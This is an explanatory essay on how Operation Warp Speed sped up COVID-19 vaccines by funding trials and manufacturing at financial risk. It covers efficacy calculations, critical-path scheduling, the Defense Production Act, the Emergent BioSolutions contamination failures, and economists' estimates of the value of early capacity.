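# Operation Warp Speed and buying speed with parallel investment

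## How vaccines are tested, and what happened in 2020

Operation Warp Speed (OWS) was a partnership between the United States government and private companies to speed the development, manufacture and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. It ran from May 2020 to February 2021. In December 2020 the US regulator authorized two vaccines for emergency use, the first of them eleven months to the day after scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the virus. The trade publication BioCentury recalled that critics of the plan had pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years. The testing followed familiar steps, and the main differences were the timing and who carried the financial risk. The government paid to run steps side by side that companies normally take one after another, before anyone knew which vaccines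 would work.

### The usual sequence

Vaccine development begins in the laboratory, where researchers look for a part of the virus or bacterium that the immune system can learn to recognize and build a candidate vaccine around it. For COVID-19 this was the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. Researchers then test the candidate on cells and animals to see whether it provokes an immune response and whether it does obvious harm. In some experiments they vaccinate animals and then expose them to the virus. Success in animals only imperfectly predicts success in people, so the candidate must also be tested in people. Before the first human injection, the developer must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, which has 30 days to object.

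FDA's *Vaccine Development* describes the three phases that trials in people usually follow. Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 volunteers, most of them healthy. Researchers gradually raise the dose and watch for bad reactions. Phase 2 involves hundreds of people of more varied age and health. Researchers compare several doses and measure the immune response, usually against a control group that receives something else. Neither phase can show that a vaccine prevents disease, because too few of the volunteers would catch it even without the vaccine. Phase 3 tests this in thousands of people. Researchers randomly assign each volunteer to the vaccine or a control, often a placebo (an injection with no vaccine in it), and then wait to see who falls ill. A phase 3 study can last up to four years, according to the guide *Understanding Vaccine Clinical Studies*.

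If the results are good, the company applies for a licence. Its application covers the factory as well as the laboratory and trial data. FDA inspectors examine the plant, and the company must show that its batches are consistent, since the trial results may not hold for a batch that differs from those tested. Even after licensing, the company cannot ship a batch until FDA releases it. Companies make some vaccine during the trials to supply the volunteers and prove the manufacturing process, but they normally wait for approval before starting full-scale production.

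The time this process takes varies considerably, and the estimates are loose. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* (Golob, Lugogo and colleagues, 2021) gives the traditional timeline as more than ten years. OWS planners assumed 73 months for a typical vaccine and aimed for 14, according to the Department of Defense's *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process*, a one-page chart from the summer of 2020.

Testing a vaccine in phases partly protects volunteers, since 30,000 people should not be given an injection that the first 50 could not tolerate. But a fair amount of the waiting between phases protects the company's money, as two manufacturers explained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that every phase is expensive, especially the later ones, and that each result helps a firm judge whether the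 next phase is likely to succeed. A phase 1 programme typically costs an estimated $14 million to $25 million. A company whose vaccine fails after it has also run a phase 3 trial and equipped a factory may lose many times that. Firms therefore pause between phases. Officials at one company told GAO that they might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3.

### Vaccine efficacy

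The main result of a phase 3 trial is a single number, the vaccine's efficacy:

efficacy = 1 − (disease rate among the vaccinated ÷ disease rate among those given placebo)

Suppose 10,000 people receive the vaccine and 10,000 receive a placebo. Over the following months, 100 people in the placebo group fall ill (1 percent) and 20 in the vaccine group (0.2 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.2, so the efficacy is 0.8, or 80 percent, meaning the vaccine prevented about four-fifths of the illness that would otherwise have occurred. Only one vaccinated person in 500 falls ill in this example, though people often misread 80 percent efficacy as meaning that 20 percent of the vaccinated will get the disease.

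Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech tested their vaccine in a trial with more than 43,000 volunteers. The main analysis was based on 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the efficacy is close to 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Moderna's trial had 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, which gives 94 percent. Golob and colleagues list 95 percent confidence intervals (the ranges of efficacy reasonably compatible with the data) of 90.3 to 97.6 percent for Pfizer-BioNTech and 89.3 to 96.8 percent for Moderna.

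The precision of these figures depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of volunteers. The main analysis of the Pfizer-BioNTech trial included only five severe cases, four of them in the placebo group. The same formula gives an efficacy of 75 percent against severe disease, but the interval runs from about −153 percent to 99.5 percent, and a negative efficacy means more disease among the vaccinated. Those five cases alone could not rule out that the vaccine was useless against severe illness. Moderna's trial had 30 severe cases, all in the placebo group, which is far better evidence. The trial designers anticipated this problem and made any laboratory-confirmed case with symptoms the main outcome because, as Golob and colleagues explain, a trial that had to show an effect on severe disease or death would have needed many more people and might have taken longer.

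### Emergency authorization and full licence

The FDA can allow a vaccine into use through a full licence or an emergency use authorization (EUA). Peter Marks, then head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, sets out the legal standard for each in *EUA of Vaccines* (2021). For a full licence, the company must show through adequate and well-controlled trials that the product is "safe, pure, potent". An EUA is temporary and is for declared emergencies in which patients have no approved alternative. The government introduced it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has a lower standard, requiring that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

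That wording is broad. In August 2020 FDA issued an EUA for convalescent plasma, blood plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19, on the grounds that it might make the illness less severe. The agency later narrowed the authorization to plasma with high levels of antibodies.

Because vaccines are given to millions of healthy people, FDA asked for much more than the law required for an EUA. It wanted a large phase 3 trial to show clear and compelling efficacy of at least 50 percent, and it wanted outside advisers to meet publicly before any decision. In practice, the largest remaining difference between an EUA and a licence was the length of follow-up. The December authorizations relied on a median of about two months of safety monitoring, whereas a licence application typically includes at least six months for everyone in the study. FDA told GAO that most adverse events appear within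 a month and a half of vaccination, which supports the view that two months was enough for an initial authorization. The trials continued after authorization, and FDA expected the companies to apply for full licences. Pfizer and BioNTech received theirs on 23 August 2021, eight months after their EUA.

### From sequence to authorization

Most of the contract and trial dates below come from *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) kept updating through 2020.

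| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the genetic sequence of the virus |
| 16 March | Moderna's phase 1 trial begins, with the first injection of its vaccine |
| 30 March | HHS announces $456 million for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine |
| 16 April | HHS makes up to $483 million available to Moderna |
| 15 May | President Donald Trump announces OWS |
| 21 May | HHS announces up to $1.2 billion for the vaccine from AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford |
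| 22 July | HHS agrees to pay Pfizer up to $1.95 billion for 100 million doses |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech both start phase 3 |
| 31 August | AstraZeneca starts phase 3 in the United States |
| Late September | Johnson & Johnson starts phase 3 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first phase 3 results |
| 20 November | Pfizer and BioNTech apply for an EUA |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for an EUA |
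| 11 December | FDA authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 14 December | Vaccination of the US public begins |
| 18 December | FDA authorizes the Moderna vaccine |

Moderna's vaccine had already been in human trials for two months when OWS was named. Years of earlier research on messenger RNA (the genetic material in both authorized vaccines) and on the spike protein contributed more to the speed of those first weeks than the programme did, so the case for OWS has to rest mainly on what happened afterwards.

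Moderna went from its first human injection to phase 3 in a little over four months. General Gustave Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, told the Senate that Ebola vaccines had taken twelve months to make the same progression after the 2014 outbreak in West Africa, even though researchers already had preclinical data when that outbreak began. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine went from its trial's first volunteer to authorization in four and a half months, including three weeks of FDA review.

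Pfizer's case complicates any simple account of the programme's success. Pfizer finished first, but it ran its phase 3 trial without OWS support and took no OWS money to develop the vaccine. It did have the July purchase contract, and experts have disagreed about how much that contract sped up its work.

### Who ran the programme, and what it promised

In a memo of 12 April 2020, Robert Kadlec, the head of emergency preparedness at HHS, and Marks at FDA proposed putting the scattered vaccine efforts under a single authority, on the model of the Manhattan Project. HHS and the Department of Defense ran the program jointly. Alex Azar, the health secretary, and Mark Esper, the defense secretary, oversaw it, and Christopher Miller replaced Esper late in the year. Moncef Slaoui, who had led the vaccines division at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, became chief adviser, and Perna, an army logistics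 commander, was chief operating officer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped run the trials. Most of the contracts with companies went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of HHS that pays for defences against pandemics and biological attacks.

The FDA was in a delicate position because it would have to judge vaccines that the rest of the government was paying for. The June 2020 edition of HHS's fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), lists the FDA as part of the partnership, but the edition in circulation at the end of the year does not. Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, insisted there was a bright line between the programme and his agency, which advised companies on their trials but remained the independent regulator.

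Congress initially directed almost $10 billion to the effort, including more than $6.5 billion for BARDA and $3 billion for NIH research. GAO found that by 31 December 2020 the two departments had legally committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. In late February 2021, Perna cited a larger figure of more than $31 billion in contracts, which appears to cover the whole operation, including treatments.

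The program's delivery target changed with the date and the speaker. In the April memo, the target was broad public access by October 2020. On launch day HHS promised only "substantial quantities" by January 2021, according to KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine*, while CIDRAP's *Trump taps new team to develop, deploy COVID-19 vaccine* gave the aim as 300 million doses by the same month. Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year. In June HHS was still aiming to deliver all 300 million by January. The later edition of the fact sheet has a much easier target, 300 million doses with "the initial doses available by January 2021", and GAO used this version. Both vaccines authorized in December need two injections, so even 300 million doses of them would have covered only 150 million people.

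OWS met the easier version of its deadline with a little over two weeks to spare, but it missed its quantity target. Perna reported just over 20 million doses delivered by the end of 2020, about a fifteenth of the target. The companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, and GAO concluded in February that the programme had not yet met its production goal. By 6 January, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recorded 17.3 million doses distributed but only 5.3 million injected. Its count of deliveries was lower than Perna's.

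## Risking money instead of weakening the evidence

Researchers running a phase 3 trial must wait until enough volunteers have fallen ill to tell whether the vaccine works. But the usual pause before phase 3 exists partly to protect the company's money. If the government offers to cover any loss, the company can start phase 3 at once, and the trial will produce much the same evidence up to half a year sooner.

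OWS relied on the difference between delays that gather evidence, which cannot be cut without weakening it, and delays that only prevent waste, which can be cut if somebody agrees to pay. The drug industry calls cutting the second kind working "at risk". *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months*, which describes how chemists scaled up a COVID-19 pill, explains that this risk is financial and does not fall on patients or workers. Financial risk here means the chance of paying for something that turns out to be useless, while evidential risk is the chance of accepting a vaccine that does not work or does harm. The leaders of OWS said that they took a great deal of financial risk and cut no corners on safety. In Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Slaoui said his team had gone through the whole process and worked out "the parts we can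 accelerate and those we shouldn't".

### The critical path

Removing a wait speeds up a project only if the wait was holding up the rest of the work. Planners have been able to check this precisely since the late 1950s. In December 1956 the chemical company DuPont asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to try to improve its construction scheduling, and Walker sought help from James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand. Kelley and Walker (1959) described their method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*.

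The planner lists every job, how long it takes and which other jobs must finish before it can begin. The earliest a job can start is when the last of those jobs finishes. Working forward through the list gives the earliest date on which the whole project can end. Working backward from that date gives the latest time each job can finish without delaying the project. A job with no slack is critical, and the chain of critical jobs from start to end is the critical path. Its length is the project's shortest possible duration. In *The origins of CPM*, Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) admit that they had called it the "main chain" and that the better name came from the developers of PERT, a rival scheduling system.

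Suppose a vaccine trial takes twelve months and building the factory takes six. If the builders wait for the trial result, both jobs lie on the critical path and the factory opens after eighteen months. If they start when the trial starts, the project takes twelve months and the factory has six months of slack, so paying overtime to build it in five months would not finish the project sooner.

Kelley and Walker tried the method on a $10 million chemical plant, which their team divided into 393 construction jobs. The computer found a schedule two months shorter than the conventional estimate at no extra cost, and one four months shorter for a 1 percent rise in direct costs. This was possible because only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. They thought a manager who did not know which ones would have protested, then asked for a huge sum and hurried every job on the site. But DuPont did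 not run the project on these schedules, so the savings were only estimates.

Their model also explains why speed gets more expensive. Each job has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a "crash" duration, which no amount of money can shorten. The cheapest way to save the first day is to shorten the critical job that costs least to speed up. As the schedule tightens, more jobs become critical, the cheaper ways to save time run out, and eventually no job on the critical path can go any faster.

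Research is harder to schedule than construction because nobody knows which results will come in. The economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer studied this problem in American weapons programmes and published a book on it in 1962. Scherer (2011) recalls in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that they saw three ways to save time: put more people on the work, start a later test before learning everything useful from an earlier one, or try several approaches at once. A project should keep spending on speed until saving another month would cost as much as that month is worth. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that there was no trade-off between time and cost and that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He had a point about projects that drag on, since they incur overheads for longer. But once a project is no longer dragging on, finishing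 sooner does cost more, and Scherer (1966) derived this trade-off in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* under a variety of assumptions about uncertain research.

DuPont's builders mostly could not change the order of their jobs, because nobody can pour concrete before the forms are up. Some steps in vaccine development must also follow a fixed order. But Kelley and Walker also allowed for jobs that could not begin until someone authorized the funds, and much of the usual vaccine sequence waits on funding in this way.

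### What a month has to be worth

Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and the vaccine it would make has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. Building the factory before the trial result would bring doses six months sooner if the vaccine works, but the factory would be worthless if it fails.

A company that waits for the result builds only if the vaccine succeeds, so its expected spending is 0.3 × $1 billion, or $0.3 billion. A company that builds early spends the full $1 billion either way. The difference of $0.7 billion is the expected waste. In exchange, the early builder has a 30 percent chance of gaining six months, which is an expected gain of 1.8 months. Building early therefore pays if a month is worth more than $0.7 billion ÷ 1.8, or about $0.39 billion. In general:

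break-even value of a month = (1 − p) × C ÷ (p × m)

where p is the chance of success, C the cost of the factory and m the number of months saved.

| Chance of success | Months saved | Break-even value of a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | $0.11 billion |
| 30% | 6 | $0.39 billion |
| 30% | 3 | $0.78 billion |
| 7% | 6 | $2.2 billion |

The formula assumes that the factory costs the same whenever it is built and has no other use. Less money is wasted if the plant can switch to another vaccine, and more if it has to be rebuilt because the recipe changed. Six months is a realistic figure. Gary Disbrow, BARDA's acting director, says in Bloomberg Opinion's *Covid-19 Vaccine Push Lacks a Key Ingredient* that waiting for phase 3 results would have delayed the start of manufacturing by six to eight months. The 7 percent row is a pessimistic case. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating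 Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, cites research finding that fewer than 7 percent of vaccine candidates sponsored outside industry are licensed.

In 2020 a month saved was worth far more than any figure in the table. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) puts the loss of world output at about $500 billion a month, and cites an estimate of around $800 billion a month for the United States alone, including damage to health. The American figure is about 2,000 times the $0.39 billion break-even. No single factory could have prevented all of that loss, because the first doses reach few people and a rival vaccine might arrive at the same time. But if this factory's early doses prevented just 1 percent of the American loss, a month would still be worth $8 billion, about 20 times the break-even.

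A company making the same calculation gets a different answer, because it receives about the same price for a vaccine this year or next. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that early COVID-19 vaccine capacity was worth $5,800 to the world for each course of vaccination, while the most the United States paid for a course was $40. Waiting can therefore be sensible for a firm even when the country loses heavily from the delay. For this reason, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) argue in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that governments should pay for capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure. OWS did roughly that for five companies, covering 80 or 100 percent of the financial risk, as Slaoui explains in BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021).

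### Other ways of going faster

A regulator can save time without extra spending by asking for less evidence. Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020), in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, give the example of HIV drugs, which US regulators let companies submit before completing large human trials. That may well have been right for patients with a deadly disease, but it saved time by reducing the evidence required.

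OWS did not save time only by spending money either. The companies gave regulators more efficacy data than is typical for vaccines, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*, but the first authorizations were based on a shorter safety follow-up than a licence application usually has. In June 2020, Hanney and colleagues thought the worldwide vaccine effort was running a "greater (but proportionate) risk to safety than usual". Some teams were still testing their vaccines in animals when they began phase 1.

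Better organization also saves time, without gambling on the result. In a rolling review, for instance, the company submits each part of its application as soon as it is ready instead of waiting until the whole application is finished. CEPI (2022), an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, uses the term "white space" for the idle gaps between critical activities. Closing these gaps is worthwhile even for a vaccine that will probably fail, as long as doing so costs little.

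Speed also depends on preparation. CEPI estimates that developers using the best existing methods could have a vaccine in 250 to 300 days, 15 to 25 percent faster than the quickest COVID-19 vaccines. The estimate assumes that they have already made a vaccine for a related pathogen on a rapid-response platform. OWS also relied on years of earlier research, which it could not have bought with a contract signed in May 2020.

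### Four conditions

The case for spending money to save time depends on four conditions:

1. The delay protects money and not evidence.
2. Whatever the money is supposed to buy is available in time.
3. Someone sets the evidence threshold beforehand, and someone independent judges whether the result meets it.
4. The delay costs more than the expected waste.

Many delays protect the evidence as well as money. An engineer who waits for a test result avoids building the wrong thing and also learns what the right thing is. Skipping the wait can also lose time. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* warns that when an intermediate step fails in a compressed programme, the developers have to go back several steps.

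The American military often takes this risk by starting to produce weapons before it has finished testing them. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes two cases that went badly. The Army bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns before the programme ended in 1985, after tests had raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness. That was a costly failure, but the tests still influenced the decision to stop. The B-1B bomber is more worrying. Its production was due to begin about three years before development testing finished, and serious faults in its system for jamming Soviet radar came to light several years into production, when there were already aircraft to fix.

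Glass also compared 14 weapons programmes from the 1970s. Unit costs averaged 288 percent of plan in the four programmes with the most overlap between testing and production, and 193 percent in the five with the least. However, overlap explained only about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. With so few programmes, this is weak evidence either way, but it gives little support to the idea that overlap usually backfires. Vaccines also have an advantage over bombers, because a company can make doses early and store them until the regulator decides.

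Spending more can't speed up a project if the skilled people it needs aren't available in time. On one project, Kelley and Walker's schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and allowing for this made the critical path about 20 percent longer. Space can also be short, as when a crowded site has room for five workers and the plan calls for ten. Building spare capacity in advance is only a partial answer. Slaoui told BioCentury that a factory sitting idle until the next pandemic is useless, because nobody has validated it and it has no trained staff. When several companies expand at once, they also compete for the same equipment and technicians, so a purchase that would work for one company may fail if they all attempt it.

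A funder that has spent a billion dollars on a vaccine wants it to pass its trials. Slaoui told BioCentury that OWS discussed every aspect of the trials with the five companies it funded and had the final say because it was taking the financial risk. Bloomberg Opinion also raised concerns about political pressure, since Trump had made his preferences clear and Hahn had already reversed himself on emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, an ineffective COVID-19 treatment that the president favoured. Slaoui answered that independent committees and the FDA's outside advisers would examine the results. These reviewers can still come under pressure. A threshold published in advance helps them justify rejecting a vaccine that falls short, but it does not settle how long they should keep monitoring for side effects.

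Risking money this way makes sense when delay would cost more than the waste. Before any results exist, someone has to estimate the chance of success, the months saved and the value of each month, and the people with the best information are often those asking for the money. D'Souza and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell when lavish spending becomes excessive. They argue that spending too little is the worse mistake in a crisis, which is hard to dispute when losses run to $26 billion a day.

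Few problems are that urgent. When there is time, funders can try the most promising idea first, learn from it, and pay for the next only if they need it. D'Souza and colleagues apply this to cancer, which kills about 600,000 Americans a year, close to the number COVID-19 killed each year during the pandemic. But cancer does not close schools or shut down the economy, and they think the research it still needs may be so basic that going step by step is better.

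## Manufacturing before the trial results

OWS applied the case for at-risk spending most directly to manufacturing. The government paid companies to set up production and make doses while their trials were still running, on the understanding that the doses would go unused if the vaccine failed.

*Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, by the economist Chad Bown (2022), describes two stages of vaccine production, which usually take place in separate plants. In the first, workers make the drug substance, the active ingredient, in bulk. In the second, known as fill and finish, they prepare it for injection and seal it in sterile vials. A developer that does not own the plant must also transfer its process, which means teaching another company's staff to make the vaccine and checking that their batches match. Perna told the Senate that the government paid for all of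 this early, from refurbishing plants to training staff and buying vials. The aim was to have each production process running and ready for FDA inspection when phase 3 ended.

The companies arranged manufacturing in different ways. Moderna had never sold a product, so it hired Lonza to make the drug substance in New Hampshire and Catalent to fill vials in Indiana. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a Baltimore plant that BARDA had kept in reserve since 2012. Pfizer used its own plants and made room by having outside manufacturers make more of its existing medicines.

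Some of the investments failed. Australia's government had agreed, at its own risk, to pay $1 billion for 51 million doses of a vaccine from the University of Queensland. The developers abandoned it during human trials because it caused false positives on HIV tests. In the United States, the FDA had still not authorized the vaccines from AstraZeneca, Novavax or the Sanofi-GSK partnership by the end of 2021, although each had a contract potentially worth $1 billion or more. The government did not always pay the full sum upfront. Moderna's first contract, for example, set milestones at which officials could decide to stop.

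### Scarce supplies

Experts told GAO that most vaccine plants were already busy before the pandemic, so companies had to build new capacity or displace other products. The companies also competed for the same materials. Managers at one plant said they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers used to ship within one week, and had trouble getting disposable reactor bags and certain chemicals. Glass vials were also in short supply.

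The government's main tool was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets federal agencies put a priority rating on a contract. A supplier must fill a rated order before any unrated one if it cannot otherwise deliver on time. The company holding the rated contract must pass the rating on to its suppliers, who pass it on to theirs, and so on down the supply chain. The law also protects suppliers from lawsuits by customers whose orders they delay to fill rated ones. By December 2020 officials had placed ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies.

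Corning, which makes glass vials, received $204 million to expand and used the ratings to get its own supplies sooner. One of its executives said in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Inside Operation Warp Speed's $18 Billion Sprint for a Vaccine* that the company was working at least three times faster than it would have otherwise. That estimate comes from a company the programme was paying, but the mechanism is plausible.

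Officials also dealt with delays one at a time. When a supplier told the Baltimore plant that parts for a bioreactor (the steel tank in which cells grow) would not arrive until November or December, officials called the supplier to say that the order could not wait. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction, including two extra production suites at one site. The State Department sped up visas for the foreign technicians and engineers needed to install, test and certify equipment made overseas. OWS asked for 16 military staff to work in quality control at two plants until the plants could hire their own.

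A priority rating moves one order ahead of others without increasing the supply of vials. Catalent had to break a contract to fill vials of Tepezza, a thyroid eye disease drug, because a vaccine order took precedence. Pfizer refused a rating in July 2020, ran into supply problems and obtained one in December. Bown suggests Pfizer may have fallen behind because the other vaccine companies had priority.

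The law also bars suppliers from charging more for rated orders, which removes one of the usual rewards for expanding. Bown thinks this may have made the shortages worse. *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) describes the priority contracts as a response to global shortages, not their cause. Both claims can be true, since worldwide demand could have created shortages that the price rule then prolonged. How much the ratings helped overall is uncertain, and Michigan Public (2021) reported that the law's effectiveness was difficult to track.

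### How many doses were ready

OWS had doses ready to ship within 24 hours of each December authorization, which would have been impossible if the companies had waited for the trial results before making any. But the initial stock was small. Pfizer had expected to deliver 40 million doses in 2020 and delivered about half that.

GAO's February 2021 audit shows that production was behind. Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, 32 percent of the 200 million they were due to provide by 31 March. To meet that target, they had to supply more than twice as many doses in the next two months as they had up to then.

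This was less alarming than it looks, because vaccine plants start slowly and build up. By Bown's count, Americans had access to more than 250 million doses by the end of April, including some from Johnson & Johnson. His figures are estimates from the data firm Airfinity and seem high, since they imply 103 million doses by the end of February, while Perna reported about 75 million delivered by the 25th. So it is unclear whether the companies met the March deadline, but if they missed it, the delay was probably a matter of weeks.

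### The Emergent plant in Baltimore

The government paid for capacity at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant, which mostly failed to produce usable vaccine. Emergent had long supplied the national stockpile with anthrax vaccine. In May 2020 the government awarded the company a $628 million contract without competitive bidding. In July Emergent agreed to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for $482 million and AstraZeneca's for $174 million.

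*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), by staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reports that BARDA found "failure of quality systems" at Emergent's plant on 1 April 2020. FDA inspectors found that month that employees lacked training and that the plant did not do enough to keep products separate. In June the FDA told Emergent that the plant was not ready for commercial production. When a colleague suggested that the quality group had room to improve, Sean Kirk, Emergent's head of manufacturing, called that "a huge understatement" and said he had been warning senior executives for a few years. Emergent started making AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July anyway, before it had fixed all the problems.

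In October and November 2020, Emergent lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbial contamination, which AstraZeneca's specialists blamed partly on poor cleaning. In December, it lost about 30 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to contamination and equipment failure. On 5 March 2021, Johnson & Johnson got an abnormal test result from a batch made in February. Further tests showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated the batch. A Johnson & Johnson representative said that Emergent's workers had not been decontaminating or disposing of waste properly.

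Emergent told HHS about the cross-contamination three weeks later. In April the government ended AstraZeneca production at the plant and paused Johnson & Johnson's. Emergent restarted in August, after the FDA said it had no objection, and made 15 more batches by February 2022. Johnson & Johnson or Emergent rejected or abandoned six. The other nine also proved unusable, according to a later announcement from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions...* (2022).

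| What happened to the vaccine | Doses (millions) |
|---|---|
| Lost to quality failures before the pause | 240 |
| Expired in quarantine | 60 |
| Lost after the restart, first six batches | 90 |
| Lost after the restart, other nine batches | 135 |
| **Total lost** | **525** |
| Released by the FDA after testing | 180 |

On these figures, only about a quarter of the vaccine Emergent began making was cleared for use. Emergent stopped some of the lost batches partway through, so many of the 525 million were never finished doses. The total is still far more than the 85 million that the company and US officials had previously disclosed, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*. HHS had paid Emergent $330 million when it ended the contract in November 2021.

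The investigators worked for House Democrats and were examining a contract awarded under Trump, so they had a political interest in the outcome. But much of their evidence comes from Emergent's own emails, and European, Canadian and South African regulators also faulted the plant in early 2022. Emergent said it had been "open and forthcoming" with the FDA and Congress, as ABC News reported in *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds*.

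#### Did speed cause the failure?

Speed contributed to the failure but was not the only cause. The rush to find factories helps explain why the government and both companies went ahead with a plant that inspectors had criticized. Paul Mango, a senior HHS official, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the country had little idle capacity. Emergent also had to hire quickly, and in the summer of 2020 it told HHS that most of its temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

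But Kirk's warnings about quality began years before the pandemic. The plant also had four months without production to fix its problems, and then lost every batch it made after the restart. Pfizer and Moderna, working to similar deadlines, supplied more than 360 million doses to the United States by the end of June 2021. More likely, Emergent had a weak quality system, and the hurry led everyone to accept it.

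#### Did the checks catch it?

The checks on the vaccine itself worked. Johnson & Johnson's testing detected the cross-contamination, and the FDA released vaccine made before the pause only after further testing. According to the House committees, none of the compromised batches went into finished doses released from the plant.

Checks on the factory found the problems early but did not stop production. Kadlec at HHS said nobody had told him about the inspection findings before the government awarded the contract. Marks admitted that the FDA had trusted Emergent's experience too much, and told investigators "Shame on us". When the FDA visited again in February 2021, it found the plant still in breach of manufacturing rules but gave it some leniency. About an hour before the inspectors' tour on the last day of that visit, employees removed tags marking two containers of Johnson & Johnson's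 vaccine for a possible quality problem. An outside consultant concluded that they did this to avoid attracting the inspectors' attention.

The FDA kept its efficacy threshold for the trials but was more flexible about how this factory operated. The final tests protected patients from the consequences, but 195 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine were lost before the pause. Each person needed only one injection, so those doses could have vaccinated up to 195 million people.

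### What extra capacity was worth

Two papers from the same group of economists estimate the value of having factories ready early. Both measure capacity in courses per year, where a course is all the doses one person needs.

*Preparing for a Pandemic* compares three cases. In the first, companies wait for approval before investing in capacity, and deliveries begin in April 2021. In the second, they have the capacity they actually built, and deliveries begin in January. In the third, deliveries also begin in January, but companies have the larger capacity that the economists had recommended in August 2020 using their model.

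| Case | Yearly capacity (billion courses) | Benefit compared with waiting | 70% vaccinated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, waiting | Same as actual | None | October 2021 |
| US, actual | 0.45 | $390 billion | July 2021 |
| US, recommended | 1.05 | $557 billion | March 2021 |
| World, waiting | Same as actual | None | September 2022 |
| World, actual | 3.75 | $1,606 billion | June 2022 |
| World, recommended | 7.12 | $2,749 billion | October 2021 |

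The benefit of the actual investment is three months of avoided harm, worth about $130 billion a month for the United States. Some of the assumptions behind this figure are cautious. Three months is a short time to build up production after approval. The economists also assumed that treatments and other measures would already have halved the harm by the time vaccines arrived, which they later judged too optimistic. However, they assumed that people would be vaccinated as fast as factories could supply doses, but in early January 2021 less than a third of the doses distributed in the United States had been injected.

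The $390 billion is about 30 times what the government had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020. But that ratio overstates the return on OWS, because the $390 billion is measured against a world in which no company built capacity early, and it includes the capacity Pfizer built at its own risk.

The recommended capacity is so large partly because the economists expected most vaccines to fail. They gave a messenger RNA vaccine in phase 3 only about a 22 percent chance of succeeding and reaching large-scale production quickly. They later called their model modestly pessimistic. When they halved each vaccine's individual chance of failure, the best amount for rich countries to invest fell by about a quarter.

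Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated the value of vaccine capacity to the whole world over two years. They assumed that the pandemic cost $1 trillion a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for damage to health and education. They also assumed that half the capacity was available in January 2021 and the rest in April. On those assumptions, capacity for 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion, which is the source of the $5,800 per course that D'Souza and colleagues cite.

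That figure is an average, and each additional billion courses of capacity was worth much less than the one before. The first billion were worth $10.5 trillion, the second $4.5 trillion and the third $2.4 trillion. A government deciding whether to build more in early 2021 needed to know the value of a fourth billion, which Castillo and colleagues put at $989 per course if the capacity was ready in April and $576 if it was ready in July. Prices in the deals they examined ranged from $6 to $40 per course, so even the lower value was more than 14 times the highest price.

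These economists had spent 2020 urging governments to invest in capacity, so they were partly judging their own advice. Alex Tabarrok, one of the group, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that he felt "pretty good" about their work encouraging OWS. Still, the pandemic's losses were so large that building early would be justified even under much lower estimates.

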